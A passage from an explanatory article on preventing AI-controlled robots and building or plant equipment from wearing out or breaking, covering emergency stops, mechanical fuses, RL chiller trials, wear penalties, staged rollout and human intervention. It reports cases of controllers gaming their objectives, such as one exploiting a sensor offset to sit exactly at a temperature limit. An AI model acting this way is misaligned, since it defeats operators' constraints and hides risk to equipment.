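| 2 | Brings the robot to a halt and keeps the power on | The motors hold it in place | Can keep balancing if its sensors and software still work |

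According to Universal Robots' *Glossary*, the company's arms make a category 0 stop when they exceed a safety limit or when a safety-related part of the control system fails. Each joint brakes as fast as it can because the system can no longer rely on its own control of the motors, so the arm may not follow its planned path. A fence keeps people out of the way, but the arm can still swing into a fixture inside it.

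Abrupt stops also wear the robot. Rainbow Robotics' *Stop Category* warns that category 0 stops can wear the joint brakes and shorten a robot's life, and advises using them only when unavoidable. ABB's *What is a safety stop?* says one of its industrial robots uses a controlled stop by default, partly to avoid unnecessary wear. Frequent false alarms from a collision detector could therefore cause some of the damage the detector is meant to prevent.

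Cutting power works for a fixed arm because its base is bolted down and its brakes can hold the joints. A two-legged robot stays upright only by constantly moving its feet and shifting its weight. Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision* points out that without power it falls, which may be more dangerous than whatever triggered the stop. The fall can break the robot and anything it lands on. The Unitree H1 that thrashed on a crane was unusual because it was hanging from a rope and could have lost power without falling over.

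A walking robot also needs room to stop. Rainbow Robotics' *Emergency Stop Procedures* for its legged robot RBQ tells users to allow up to about a metre on flat ground and possibly more on slopes. If the robot can no longer avoid a fall, keeping its motors running may be better. The SafeFall policy by Meng and colleagues steers a falling humanoid to land on its sturdier parts, which it can't do once a category 0 stop has cut power to the motors.

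No settled standard exists for this problem yet. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, which would cover robots that balance actively, is a committee draft.

### Mechanical fuses

The last safeguard is a part that gives way before something more expensive breaks. A *slip clutch* transmits torque up to a set value and then slips. A *breakaway mount* holds a tool in place with springs, magnets or air pressure and releases it when the tool hits something. Many also open a switch that triggers a protective stop. Some machines use a cheap pin that snaps under overload.

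These devices respond to the load itself and don't need a model of the surroundings, so they suit shocks that are too quick for software to react to, such as the impacts that broke the robot footballers' knee gears. A clutch between those gears and the lower leg could protect them. If walking requires up to 4 newton-metres and the gears break at 12, a clutch that slips at 8 would allow normal walking and still protect the gears.

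The torque that causes damage has to be well above the torque the robot needs for useful movements. If a hard but useful kick requires 11 newton-metres and damage starts only slightly above that, the clutch will either slip during good kicks or leave almost no safety margin. A knee that slips mid-step can make the robot fall, and a joint that has slipped may no longer be at the angle the software expects. After a breakaway mount releases, someone usually has to refit the tool and check its alignment.

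A fuse also protects only the parts that share its load. A breakaway mount on a gripper can protect the wrist when the gripper hits a table, but it does nothing when the elbow hits a shelf. Because a fuse responds only to overload, it can't prevent fatigue.

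## How is an AI that runs building or plant equipment kept from wearing it out?

An AI that runs a building's cooling or a factory's heating usually has an objective based on energy or cost, which leaves out wear. Developers protect the equipment mainly by setting fixed limits on how often and how fast its operation can change, and they keep an older rule-based controller ready to take over. These limits can stop a machine from starting too often, but published tests focus on energy and provide little evidence about how long the equipment lasts.

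| Test | Result for energy or cost | Evidence about wear |
|---|---|---|
| Google data centres, live by 2018 | About 30% savings | None |
| Two Trane sites, live, published 2022 | 9% and 13% savings | A limit on switching, but no count of starts |
| Production data centre, live, 2025 | 14–21% savings | No breach of operating limits |
| Gas plant in Saudi Arabia, live, 2025 | 10–15% less steam, about 5% less power | None |
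| Campus chillers in Australia, 2025 | 28% savings | A penalty on switching, but no count of switches |
| Home heat pump, simulated, 2026 | Up to 11.5% higher cost at peak, with more comfort | Starts per day |
| Research factory in Germany, live for three days, 2026 | About 4% higher cost | Average run time |
| Hotel valves, advice only, 2026 | None yet | None yet |

### Setpoints and the energy objective

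*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes two trials that DeepMind and Google ran with Trane, which provides building management systems. One was at a university and the other in a complex with shops, restaurants, apartments and a clinic. At each site, an AI controlled a chiller plant, in which chillers cool water with motor-driven compressors, pumps circulate the water, and cooling towers release the heat outdoors.

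The AI mostly chose setpoints instead of driving the machines directly. If the setpoint for the water leaving a chiller is 7 °C but a sensor reads 9 °C, a simple low-level controller adjusts the compressor's speed to close the gap (Chervonyi, Dutta and colleagues, 2022, *Semi-analytical Industrial Cooling System Model for Reinforcement Learning*). This leaves the fastest adjustments to a well-understood controller. But the AI also chose how many chillers to run, and starting chillers frequently wears out their compressors.

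The reward was the negative of the energy the plant used in each five-minute step, so without constraints, a policy can earn the highest reward by leaving the building hot. In the simplest task Chervonyi and colleagues set up in their simulator, the best policy is to run no chillers.

A requirement to keep the building cool doesn't prevent an AI from constantly switching chillers on and off. In data from the trials, two chillers used more energy than one at a cooling load of about 700 kilowatts, and less at about 2,800 kilowatts. When the load hovers near the level at which one chiller and two use the same energy, the most efficient number of chillers can change every few minutes. A chiller that alternated between five minutes on and five minutes off would start 144 times a day.

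### How the system chose its settings

Every five minutes, the system went through these steps:

1. It read 50 values, such as temperatures, flow rates and which machines were on.
2. It generated combinations of up to twelve settings. A coarse grid would contain about 10 million combinations, but the system dropped any that broke one of 59 limits on the settings and kept about 100,000 at most.
3. For each combination, ten neural networks predicted the plant's energy use over the next 15 minutes and the highest or lowest values that certain sensors would reach.
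4. It discarded combinations likely to break one of 24 limits on those sensor readings. To be cautious, it added a margin based on how much the ten networks disagreed.
5. It usually picked the combination with the lowest predicted energy use, after a similar adjustment for disagreement. In 5% of steps, it tried a promising but less certain combination in order to learn more.
6. The building management system checked the chosen settings and could change them before passing them on.

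As an example of the margin in step 4, suppose a water temperature has to stay below 7.2 °C and the networks predict a peak of 7.0 °C on average. If their predictions have a standard deviation of 0.1 °C, the cautious estimate is 7.1 °C and the system keeps the combination on the list. If the standard deviation is 0.4 °C, the estimate is 7.4 °C and the system discards the combination.

The system can guarantee that it stays within the 59 limits on settings because it can check each setting directly, but it can keep to the 24 sensor limits only if its predictions are right. It met the sensor limits about as often as Trane's rule-based controller, which also broke some of them.

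The occasional experiments in step 5 came from the same filtered list, so they were much gentler than the random commands that robots such as the Open Ant start training with. The drawback was slow learning, since a day of operation produced only about 300 examples.

### Wear as a constraint

To prevent wear from frequent starts, one constraint limited chillers to one on/off cycle every two hours. This lowered the maximum number of starts from 144 a day to 12.

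Before switching off one of three chillers, the system would have to predict whether the other two could meet demand for the next two hours, because the limit prevented it from simply switching the third back on. Its networks predicted only 15 minutes ahead, which was enough for most other settings.

Luo and colleagues wrote rules, based on engineering knowledge and past data, to decide how many chillers to run. The learned part of the system chose only the remaining settings, such as temperatures and flow rates. This protects the chillers even if the learned part is wrong, but it gives up any energy the AI could have saved by choosing the number of chillers itself.

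They also left out the order in which chillers start. Operators change this order only every few weeks, and they have to balance the machines' running time over that period. A system that plans 15 minutes ahead has no good way to do that.

A limit on chiller starts protects only the chillers. One of the AI's most effective strategies was to run the cooling towers harder, which produced colder water and made the chillers' work easier. This lowered total energy use but made the tower fans work more. Luo and colleagues don't report whether the extra work affected the fans, and the reward would not have included any such effect.

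Each trial lasted three months, and the AI and Trane's controller ran on alternate days. Luo and colleagues excluded the two hours after each handover and compared hours with similar weather and cooling load. The AI used about 9% less energy than Trane's controller at one site and 13% less at the other. The comparison was demanding because engineers had tuned Trane's controller before the trials.

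### Missing and conflicting constraints

The hardest part was writing the constraints down. Facility managers could easily recognise an unacceptable situation when they saw one, but they could not list them all in advance. They had never needed to, because the rule-based controller, unlike the AI, only did what its programmers had written.

Some constraints were too strict in combination. In an invented example, one rule requires a water flow of at least 100 litres per second when two chillers are running. Another lets the flow change by at most 10 litres per second in each step. Each rule is sensible on its own, but if the second chiller starts when the flow is 80, the flow can only rise to 90 in the next step, so no setting satisfies both rules.

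Luo and colleagues ran into this kind of conflict several times. When the list of permitted combinations was empty, the AI handed control back to the rule-based controller. The team then worked out which constraints conflicted and revised them with Trane. They found other constraints that were too strict by comparing the two controllers' decisions, which sometimes showed that the rule-based controller had taken an action the constraints denied to the AI. Relaxing a constraint is fairly safe in that case, because the plant has already run that way.

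A missing constraint is harder to find than an empty list, which stops the AI immediately. When a constraint is missing, the plant runs as normal until someone notices a bad state or a machine breaks. This is a good reason to start with too many constraints and remove some later, even though the AI saves less energy at first.

A constraint can also fail because of the data it relies on. Luo and colleagues found stuck sensors, and sensors that used different units from the limits. In one case, a chiller's own thermometer read about 1 °C higher than the main supply sensor. The AI learned to raise the chiller's setpoint above the supply limit so that the main sensor read exactly the limit. This saved energy harmlessly if the main sensor was correct. But if the main sensor had been reading 1 °C too low, the water would have stayed 1 °C above the limit without triggering any alarm.

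### Checks and fallbacks in Google's data centres

The trials built on a system that Google already used to cool its data centres. In a 2016 version, operators carried out the system's recommendations by hand. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) notes that a reported 40% cut in cooling energy from this early work drew criticism because it lacked peer review and was hard to reproduce.

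By 2018, the AI controlled the cooling directly. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) lists eight safety mechanisms. The AI estimates how confident it is in each possible action and rules out those with low confidence. It runs in the cloud, where software checks its choice against limits set by the operators. The data centre's local control system then checks the instruction against its own limits.

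The second check is useful because it doesn't depend on the AI's predictions. If the cloud system misjudges how warm a room will get, the local system can still reject a setting outside the allowed range. But neither check can enforce a limit that is missing from both lists, such as how often a pump may start.

Operators can end AI control at any time, and it also ends automatically if the AI breaks a safety constraint. The older rules then take over. Google designed the handover to be gradual because suddenly changing many settings could strain the equipment. At the Trane sites, a person had to flip a switch before the AI could resume control.

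Google also kept the AI within a narrower range of conditions than the equipment could handle, accepting smaller savings. Even so, the improvement in cooling efficiency grew from 12% at launch to about 30% nine months later. Gamble and Gao don't report any effect on maintenance or equipment life.

*Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, 2025) describes a more recent system that learned from existing records. The system saved 14–21% of cooling energy during 2,000 hours of experiments in a working data centre, without breaking any safety or operational constraint. But that is less than three months, which is too short to reveal most slow wear.

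### Putting a price on wear

Developers can subtract the cost of each start from the reward instead of limiting starts. Ahmed, Dixit and Brusey (2026) did this for a simulated home heat pump in *Learning to Modulate, Not to Cycle*. They assumed that a new compressor costs €2,000 and lasts for 150,000 starts, so each start costs €2,000 / 150,000 = €0.0133. With that lifetime, a compressor that started 144 times a day would wear out in less than three years, while one that started 12 times a day would last 34 years. Large chillers will have different ratings.

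The reward added this charge to the cost of electricity and a penalty for discomfort. A controller can avoid the charge by never running the heat pump, which leaves the house cold, or by never switching it off. Ahmed and colleagues used this reward to train two learning algorithms, Soft Actor-Critic and Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), and compared them with a standard controller.

| Controller | Starts per day, peak heating period | Starts per day, typical period |
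|---|---|---|
| Standard controller | 1.07 | 1.50 |
| Soft Actor-Critic | 0 | 0 |
| PPO | 4.29 | 2.64 |

Soft Actor-Critic learned to keep the compressor running and vary its power. PPO learned to switch between off and full power, so it caused more wear than the standard controller despite the penalty. Ahmed and colleagues attribute the difference to the algorithms, because Soft Actor-Critic favours varied actions and PPO tends towards extremes. They don't mention repeating the training, so chance may also have contributed.

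Soft Actor-Critic's zero may partly reflect a flaw in the simulation, which counted the compressor as running at anything above 0.1% of its capacity. The policy sometimes ran it almost that low. According to Ahmed and colleagues, a real variable-speed compressor can't run steadily below about 10–20%, so a real unit would probably have had to switch off at those moments.

The price per start may also be too low to change much. Ahmed and colleagues calculate that Soft Actor-Critic avoided €0.20 of wear over two peak weeks and added €0.10 to the electricity bill. But their energy figure for the standard controller in that period is only about 3.5 kilowatt-hours. That is far too low for a whole house and is probably per square metre. If so, the extra electricity would cost about €10 in a 100-square-metre house. A price based only on the replacement part also leaves out the repair visit and the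 days without heating.

Musgrave, Bhattacharjee and Saha (2025), in *A Receding Horizon Reinforcement Learning Framework for Campus Chiller Energy Management*, also penalised frequent switching, in a controller for four chillers at the University of Queensland. Their reward puts supplying the right amount of cooling first and keeping the returning water within its temperature limits second, and the controller gets a large negative reward until it meets both goals. Energy use and softer goals such as infrequent switching count only after that.

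This order makes sense for the people in the buildings, but it lets the controller switch a chiller whenever that helps meet a higher-priority goal. Over a two-month evaluation, the calculated energy use was 28% lower than with the existing rules. Musgrave and colleagues don't describe a live deployment or report how often the chillers switched, so it is unclear whether the penalty worked. They report that their controller ran chillers below the minimum load more often than the existing one, though only briefly and when demand was low.

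### Factories, hotels and process plants

*Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) describes a persistent gap between reinforcement learning's successes in simulation and its use in industry. An experiment at a research factory in Darmstadt, Germany, found such a gap for both cost and wear. *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (Lademann, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) analyses a learned controller for the factory's heating network. The network includes two units that burn gas to produce both heat and electricity.

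The manufacturer says these units should run for at least three hours at a time on average, so the developers blocked any command that would switch a unit off sooner and penalised starts in the reward. In a 90-day simulation, the average run lasted 4.4 hours with the learned controller and 15.6 hours with the existing rules. The learned controller stayed within the limit but started the units about 3.5 times as often per hour of running. A hard limit prevents the worst wear, but the reward still determines how gently the equipment runs within that limit.

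On the real plant, the difference almost disappeared, with runs averaging 10.8 hours under the learned controller and 11.2 under the rules. Each test lasted only three days, long enough for just a few such runs. The learned controller also left one of the two units off throughout and frequently switched a heat store between charging and discharging. The wear measure doesn't include the heat store, so the results would not show any extra wear on its valves or pumps. The learned controller was 18% cheaper than the rules in simulation but about 4% more expensive on the real plant.

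*From Data to Valves* (Ali, Rehman and colleagues, 2026) combines a penalty with fixed limits in a system that controls cooling valves in hotels. The reward subtracts points for moving a valve. Separate software, which training can't alter, lets a valve move by at most 10 percentage points every five minutes, makes it hold its position for a minimum time and ignores very small changes. A valve therefore needs at least 50 minutes to go from closed to fully open, even if the policy's output is to open it immediately.

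Ali and colleagues also avoided a reward for using less energy than the target, because the policy could earn it by keeping the valve closed while the room overheated. Since September 2026, the system has been running in *shadow mode* for 104 units at one hotel, recording its recommendations without carrying them out. The recommendations for one type of unit missing from its training jumped between extremes, a problem that shadow mode revealed before it could wear out any valves.

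Process plants have gone further with AI control but publish less about it. The automation company Yokogawa (2025) announced that several AI agents now directly control the removal of acidic gases at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. The company trained the agents in a simulator, introduced them in three phases and connected them to the plant's existing control system so that its safety functions still applied. In early results, the plant used 10–15% less steam and amine (the chemical that absorbs the gases) and about 5% less electricity, and the process was more stable.

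A more stable process could reduce wear, because pumps and valves have fewer sudden changes to respond to. But Yokogawa's announcement doesn't mention equipment life or specify which limits protect the machinery.

### How operators could measure wear

Developers have good methods for measuring energy savings. Ali and colleagues calculate that a live test could detect a 10% saving in about four weeks, though with wide uncertainty. Wear is harder to measure because it builds up over years. Alternating controllers daily, as in the Trane trials, makes the energy comparison fairer, but both controllers use the same chillers, so if a compressor fails a year later, nobody can tell which controller wore it out.

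Operators could still compare how each controller uses the equipment. The Trane system already recorded which equipment was on, so operators could use its logs to count starts and measure the length of each run on AI days and on ordinary days. They could use logs of valve positions to calculate how far each valve moved. Publishing these figures alongside the energy savings would take almost no extra work.

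They would not capture every kind of wear, such as damage from running a chiller at very low load. To measure that, an operator with several similar plants could leave some under the old controller for a few years and compare their repair records with those of the AI-controlled plants. Until someone does this, claims that AI control extends or shortens equipment life are mostly guesses.

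## What can human operators prevent, and what happens after a breakage?

Human operators can stop damage that builds up slowly or repeats, such as an arm scraping a fixture, but they rarely react in time to prevent a single fast impact. They can prevent more by introducing a new policy in steps, so that its first mistakes happen where they do little harm. After a breakage, operators need to find the cause as well as repair the machine, because every other machine running the same policy may break the same way.

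### From simulation to routine use

A cautious introduction has five steps.

| Step | What limits the damage | Evidence for moving on |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | No hardware is at risk | Safe completion across the whole operating range |
| Support frame | A rope holds the robot up | The joints respond correctly, nothing jitters and the emergency stop works |
| One supervised robot at reduced speed | Collisions have little energy, and a person can stop the robot | Many runs without damage, and normal wear on inspection |
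| One supervised robot at full speed | Automatic limits, and a person for slower problems | The same, over enough hours for wear to show |
| Fleet | Only a few robots get the policy at first | The robots with the most hours still show normal wear |

The start-up procedure for the Unitree H1, the humanoid that thrashed on a crane, is an example of how to use a support frame. MYBOTSHOP's *Unitree H1 User Manual*, from the robot's German distributor, gives this order:

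1. Tie a rope to the robot's shoulder latch, hang it from a protective frame and raise it.
2. Switch on both batteries, listen for the ankles to reach their limits and wait another 30 seconds.
3. Switch to damping mode, in which the motors resist movement but don't cause any, and then to ready mode, in which the robot slowly takes up a starting posture.
4. Lower the robot until its feet touch the ground and its body is stable.
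5. Start the walking controller. The robot marches in place.
6. Switch to standing, lower the hook and remove the rope.

An operator who follows this order starts the walking controller only after the robot's feet are on the floor, which avoids the mistake that its handler blamed for the crane accident.

To run their own software, developers have to switch the H1 to a separate mode while it hangs in damping mode. Otherwise, the built-in controller keeps sending zero-speed commands, which can conflict with the developers' commands and make the robot jitter. If the H1 behaves abnormally, an operator can press a button combination to return it to damping mode, and it sinks slowly to the ground. If either battery runs out, the robot falls.

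How long to spend on each step depends on how rare breakages have to be. If a policy completes *n* runs without a breakage, its true breakage rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* at the usual 95% confidence level, or about 3% after 100 runs. To show that a robot breaks less than once in 1,000 hours, an operator needs about 3,000 hours without a breakage. That is 300 ten-hour shifts for one robot, or 25 shifts each for twelve robots.

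Operators can't predict wear by adding up hours from several robots. If a gear fails after 1,000 hours, twelve robots with 250 hours each haven't run long enough for the failure to appear. An operator can deal with this by running one or two robots for many more hours than the others and inspecting them often.

*Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (Kim, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes a policy used on a live production line. Two robot arms inserted and soldered the cables of electric motors for 5 hours and 10 minutes, finishing 108 motors. Two of the 324 cable operations failed. With that many operations, the true failure rate could be anywhere up to about 2%, and the run was too short to reveal much about wear.

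The company kept scripted movements for predictable work and used learned control only for the rest. When a force sensor under the motor detected a stuck cable, the arm pulled back a few millimetres and tried again. The developers also ran early versions of the policies and recorded corrective demonstrations from the states in which the policies failed. These demonstrations required only 16 seconds of extra data for inserting cables and 38 seconds for soldering.

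### Turning corrections into training data

In an *intervention*, a person takes over, corrects or halts a machine while it runs. This can prevent a breakage and teach the policy to avoid the next one. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024) used interventions to train real robot arms with a system called HIL-SERL, described in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*.

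An operator watches the arm with a 3D mouse in hand. If the policy gets stuck or heads for a state it can't recover from, the operator takes control of the arm by moving the mouse. The system saves the correction in two collections, one of human demonstrations and one of the robot's experience. The policy's own movements go only into the second. Training draws equally from both collections, so with 2,000 steps of human data and 20,000 of robot data, each step of a human correction is sampled at least ten times as often as one of the policy's own steps.

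The reward was positive when an image classifier detected a finished task and zero otherwise, apart from a small penalty for gripper movements in some tasks. It didn't penalize damage. A compliant controller with limited targets softened contact, and the operator had to spot other dangers.

| Task | Training time (hours) | Success of an imitation policy |
|---|---|---|
| Insert a memory card | 1.5 | 29% |
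| Install a solid-state drive | 1 | 79% |
| Pick up and insert a USB connector | 2.5 | 26% |
| Clip a cable in place | 1.25 | 95% |
| Fit a shelf's first side panel | 2 | 77% |
| Fit its second side panel | 1.75 | 79% |
| Fit its top panel | 1 | 35% |
| Assemble a car dashboard | 2 | 41% |
| Hand an object from one arm to the other | 2.5 | 79% |
| Fit a timing belt | 6 | 2% |
| Whip a block out of a Jenga tower | 1.25 | 8% |
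| Flip an object in a pan | 1 | 46% |

HIL-SERL succeeded in all 100 test runs of every task in the table. For most tasks, the imitation policy was trained on the same number of demonstrations and corrections, but it only learned to copy them. In the tasks for which Luo and colleagues plotted learning curves, the share of time under human control fell to zero by the end of HIL-SERL's training. They report that training did not damage the delicate computer parts, and the assembled computer booted.

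Corrections helped most with precise work. With ten times as many demonstrations but no corrections, the policy inserted the memory card in 48% of runs and never assembled the dashboard. Without corrections, it still flipped the object in the pan every time. The researchers had avoided intervening in the flipping and Jenga tasks, which involve fast movements that are hard to correct.

Other laboratories have had less success with HIL-SERL. *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) reports that HIL-SERL succeeded 58% of the time on average across five tasks, with people in control for 47% of the steps. The tasks, robots and training times differed from those in the original work, but the results show that its perfect scores don't extend to every setup.

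In *UniIntervene++*, Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026) transferred most of the operator's work to software. Their system chooses between letting the policy act, moving the arm back towards a demonstrated path, and running a scripted routine that can, for example, reopen the gripper and retry a grasp. It learns during training which option works best, and regularly runs the policy without help to check the policy's progress. They compared the system with HIL-SERL on a real arm, with 60 test runs per task.

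| Task | HIL-SERL: success | HIL-SERL: steps under human control | UniIntervene++: success | UniIntervene++: steps under human control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer a ring | 83.3% | 39.2% | 88.3% | 0.3% |
| Insert a tube | 85.0% | 39.7% | 91.7% | 2.6% |
| Insert a USB connector | 90.0% | 51.7% | 96.7% | 1.0% |
| Wipe a whiteboard | 85.0% | 63.1% | 86.7% | 0.01% |
| Fold a towel | 75.0% | 76.6% | 85.0% | 0% |
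| Average | 83.7% | 54.0% | 89.7% | 0.8% |

The six-point gain in success may be partly due to chance, but the fall in human control is far too large for chance to explain. People or software still intervened in 56% of training steps on average. The remaining human takeovers happened mostly early in training, when the policy could still enter unsafe states. In the ring task, they took up about 24 seconds of a 131-minute training run. If a person has to be ready to take over at those moments, someone still has to watch the robot for much of the run.

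### When people step in

People may not intervene at the moments that matter most for equipment. In *Q-OIL* (2026), Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues recorded eight people supervising a simulated robot in 24 training runs. The participants tended to take over when the robot had stopped making progress, rather than after a single bad action. *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026) reports similar behaviour among people supervising a robot exploring an area. Novices waited for clear signs such as a halt before intervening, and more experienced participants waited longer. One participant waited 10 to 20 seconds while the robot was stuck against a wall.

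This habit makes sense for finishing tasks but is a poor way to prevent damage. A robot that crushes an egg on its way to the plate is making good progress, so operators have no obvious reason to take over. A robot that pushes against a wall for 20 seconds may be overheating its motors. Live damage displays could show operators harm they would otherwise miss.

The way the training algorithm scores a takeover also affects what the policy learns from it. Teegavarapu and colleagues give the policy a bonus for human corrections, which creates a risk of misspecification. Suppose the robot heads for a fixture and a person steers it away. If the bonus also counts towards the movements before the takeover, the robot learns to head for fixtures. The researchers prevent this by keeping a separate estimate of future reward that leaves out the bonus.

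Lin and colleagues explain that an earlier method, RLIF, does the opposite and treats the start of an intervention as a negative reward. This could add a missing penalty to the objective without anyone writing it down. It would suit people like the facility managers in the Trane trials, who could not list every constraint in advance. But the policy learns to avoid only the kinds of damage that make people intervene.

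### Too fast for a person

A machine moving at 1 metre per second travels 0.7 metres during a human reaction time of 0.7 seconds. If it then slows at 5 m/s², it travels another 10 centimetres before stopping. Epson's *Appendix B*, part of a manual for its robot arms, gives stopping times and distances from the moment the emergency stop is triggered, so they exclude the operator's reaction time.

Reaction times to robots vary widely. *A Model of Human Reaction Time to Dangerous Robot Arm Movements* (Helander, Karwan and Etherton, 1987) cites an experiment in which a robot moved towards people who expected it to rise. They took an average of 0.53 seconds to press the stop button, and a reaction two standard deviations slower than average would take 1.42 seconds.

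In a pilot experiment, nine men watched for a robot arm to overshoot its target. They reacted in about 0.4 seconds when the arm moved at 15 centimetres per second and 0.25 seconds at 45, because the faster overshoot was easier to notice. The faster arm still travelled farther before it stopped, 10.9 centimetres compared with 6. The men knew an overshoot might come and had nothing else to do. Beauchamp (1989), in *A study of human performance*, found that robots travelled farther when the observer had a demanding second task, when the light was poor or when the movement began at the edge of the observer's view.

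The same arithmetic gives a speed limit for protecting equipment. If a gripper is 5 centimetres from a fixture and the operator needs 0.53 seconds to react, the gripper has to move slower than about 9 centimetres per second. For the slow reaction of 1.42 seconds, the limit is about 3.5 centimetres per second. Both figures ignore the arm's stopping distance.

A person therefore cannot prevent an individual hard landing like those that broke the robot footballers' knees, but someone who hears the feet slamming into the floor can stop the robot before it takes another thousand steps.

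In *Improving dependability in robotized bolting operations* (2025), operators needed 3 to 10 seconds to get from stopping a robot to controlling it by hand. They completed 19 of 20 recoveries. In the failed attempt, the robot collided with itself and the operator didn't notice. *ROVE* (2026), which concerns humanoid robots, cites evidence that a mismatch at takeover can also make a robotic hand jump to a new pose.

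### Lapses of attention and false alarms

Supervisors also miss things. In *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance*, Ficarella, Maille and colleagues (2026) asked twelve people to monitor a simulated autopilot for about 90 minutes and judge each significant change it made. The changes came 8 to 92 seconds apart. Participants reacted more slowly after longer waits and did not respond in about 10% of trials. The judgements were fairly difficult, which may explain some of the missing responses. *The Sustained Attention Paradox* reports that even highly trained lifeguards become significantly less vigilant within ten minutes of continuous watching.

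Better policies can make this worse. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* describes an "automation conundrum", in which the more reliable the automation is, the less likely its supervisors are to notice a problem and intervene effectively. A robot that needs help for 24 seconds in two hours is hard to supervise for this reason.

Operators also have to decide whether an odd movement is dangerous. Helander and colleagues model this as a threshold that depends on how common dangerous movements are and how serious each kind of mistake is. In an invented example, an unnecessary stop costs $100 and a crash costs $10,000, so stopping is worthwhile if the chance of a crash is above about 1%. If managers complain so much about stops that each unnecessary one feels like a $2,000 mistake to the operator, the threshold rises to about 17%, and the operator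 lets many more dangerous movements continue. Helander and colleagues warn that pressure to "keep the line moving" can have this effect.

### One person supervising many robots

In *HELP* (Zhai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), two people supervised twelve robots during training. One stayed at a remote control station and took over robots that needed help. The other walked among the robots, called for takeovers and reset the scenes. A neural network also predicted when a robot needed help. The trained policies succeeded in 80–95% of runs on four real tasks. The system was designed to get the most training out of each hour of human work, and damage prevention was not a measure of success.

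*Reverse to Advance* (2026) estimates how busy one operator would be with ten robots. In a test-tube task, a single robot needed 42 seconds of help during 1,365 seconds of operation, or about 3%, so ten would occupy the operator 31% of the time. For the other three tasks, the estimates range from 8.5% to 23.6%.

These averages understate the difficulty of the job because they don't include waiting times. If the ten robots need help independently of one another, then when one asks for help, there is about a one in four chance that at least one of the other nine already needs it. A robot that can pause safely loses only time, but one holding a slipping glass may drop it.

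Nobody can watch ten robots closely at once, so software has to alert the operator. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026), a survey, recommends triggering handovers to the operator with explicit signals, such as the policy's uncertainty, instead of ad hoc judgement. *Physical AI* (2026) adds that the handover delay needs an upper limit. The robot must then be able to stay safe without help for that long.

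Another approach is to make supervision unnecessary. *How to train your robot with deep reinforcement learning* (Ibarz, Tan and colleagues, 2021) describes robots that practised unattended in front of a bin. The bin's tilted edges kept objects from falling out, and the robots could move only within the bin.

### What to do after a breakage

When a machine breaks something, its operators need to:

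1. **Make it safe.** An H1 operator can put the robot into damping mode and reattach the rope. Building staff can return control of a chiller plant to the older rules.
2. **Keep the evidence.** Before restarting, copy the logs and record the software version, the load and the surroundings. Keep the broken part.
3. **Inspect the rest of the machine.** A shock that broke one gear may have cracked the next.
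4. **Identify the cause**, then change whatever produced it.
5. **Retest.** Recreate the situation that led to the damage, and repeat the steps for a new policy, starting in simulation or on the support frame.
6. **Check sister machines**, and limit their speed or load until the fix is ready.

The cause determines which sister machines are most at risk.

| Kind of cause | What the evidence would show | What to change | Which other machines to check |
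|---|---|---|---|
| The objective omitted a cost | Many earlier runs contain the same harmful movement and scored well | The reward or a constraint | All that run the policy, starting with those with the most hours |
| A sound policy ran outside its operating range | The load, floor or temperature was unlike anything in training | The permitted conditions, or the training | Those working in similar conditions |
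| Poor coordination | Each log looks normal alone, but together they show a conflict | The rules for sharing space or equipment | Those at sites with a similar layout |
| A component failed | A part or sensor departed from its specification before the damage | The part or the inspection schedule | Those with parts from the same batch |

Robot makers rarely publish a dated account of this process, but carmakers have to report safety defects. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), filed with the US road safety regulator NHTSA, covers a driverless Waymo taxi that hit a wooden utility pole in Phoenix on 21 May 2024. The taxi was pulling over at low speed without passengers. It was somewhat damaged, and nobody was hurt.

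A Waymo safety committee began overseeing the analysis the next day. It found that such a collision could happen only if the pole was in the taxi's path and within the boundaries of the road, the map lacked a hard edge around the pole, the perception system gave the pole a low "damage score", and there was no other object nearby that the taxi would avoid. Waymo updated the software and the map, and all 672 affected vehicles had both updates by 6 June, 16 days after the collision.

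The software apparently treated hitting a pole as nearly harmless, which resembles a penalty omitted from the objective. But the low damage score came from the perception system, so the objective may have been sound and its input wrong. The form's entry for the cause is "not reported". NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) similarly leaves open whether Waymo taxis entered motorway construction zones because they wrongly prioritised avoiding other hazards, failed to recognise the zones, or both.

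Waymo could act quickly because it owned every affected taxi and knew which software and map each one used. A company that has sold its robots would first have to find them and persuade their owners to install the update.

### Reliability figures from deployed robots

Few operators publish how often their robots break. Figure's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* describes one of the longer humanoid deployments, in which robots loaded more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts over more than 1,250 hours at a car plant in South Carolina. Figure aimed for no interventions and more than 99% correct placement in each shift, but Assembly Magazine notes that the company did not share data on how well the robots met these targets.

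Figure reports "minimal hardware failures" without giving a number. The forearm failed most often, which the company attributes to tight packaging, three directions of movement and heat. In the next model, Figure removed a circuit board and the moving cables from the wrist. The redesign suggests a weak component, but a policy that moved the wrist more violently than necessary could also have worn it out. Telling these explanations apart would require records of the wrist's movements as well as its failures.

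ROBEL reports a more useful figure, one broken motor about every 480 hours. If each deployed robot had a comparable figure, buyers could plan spare parts, and developers could check whether a new policy broke hardware more often than the old one.

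## What changes when a language model writes or gives the commands?

Language models, the AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, contain knowledge that nobody wrote into a robot's objective, for example that water ruins electronics. But in tests from 2026 they often failed to act on it, so equipment still needs limits outside the model. The risk also depends on whether the model advises a technician, writes code for a machine or operates the machine directly.

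Suppose a manager wants a tank emptied by noon and forgets to mention that the pump must not run dry. Running dry could wreck the pump's seals.

| Role of the model | How the missing detail becomes damage | Where someone or something can catch it |
|---|---|---|
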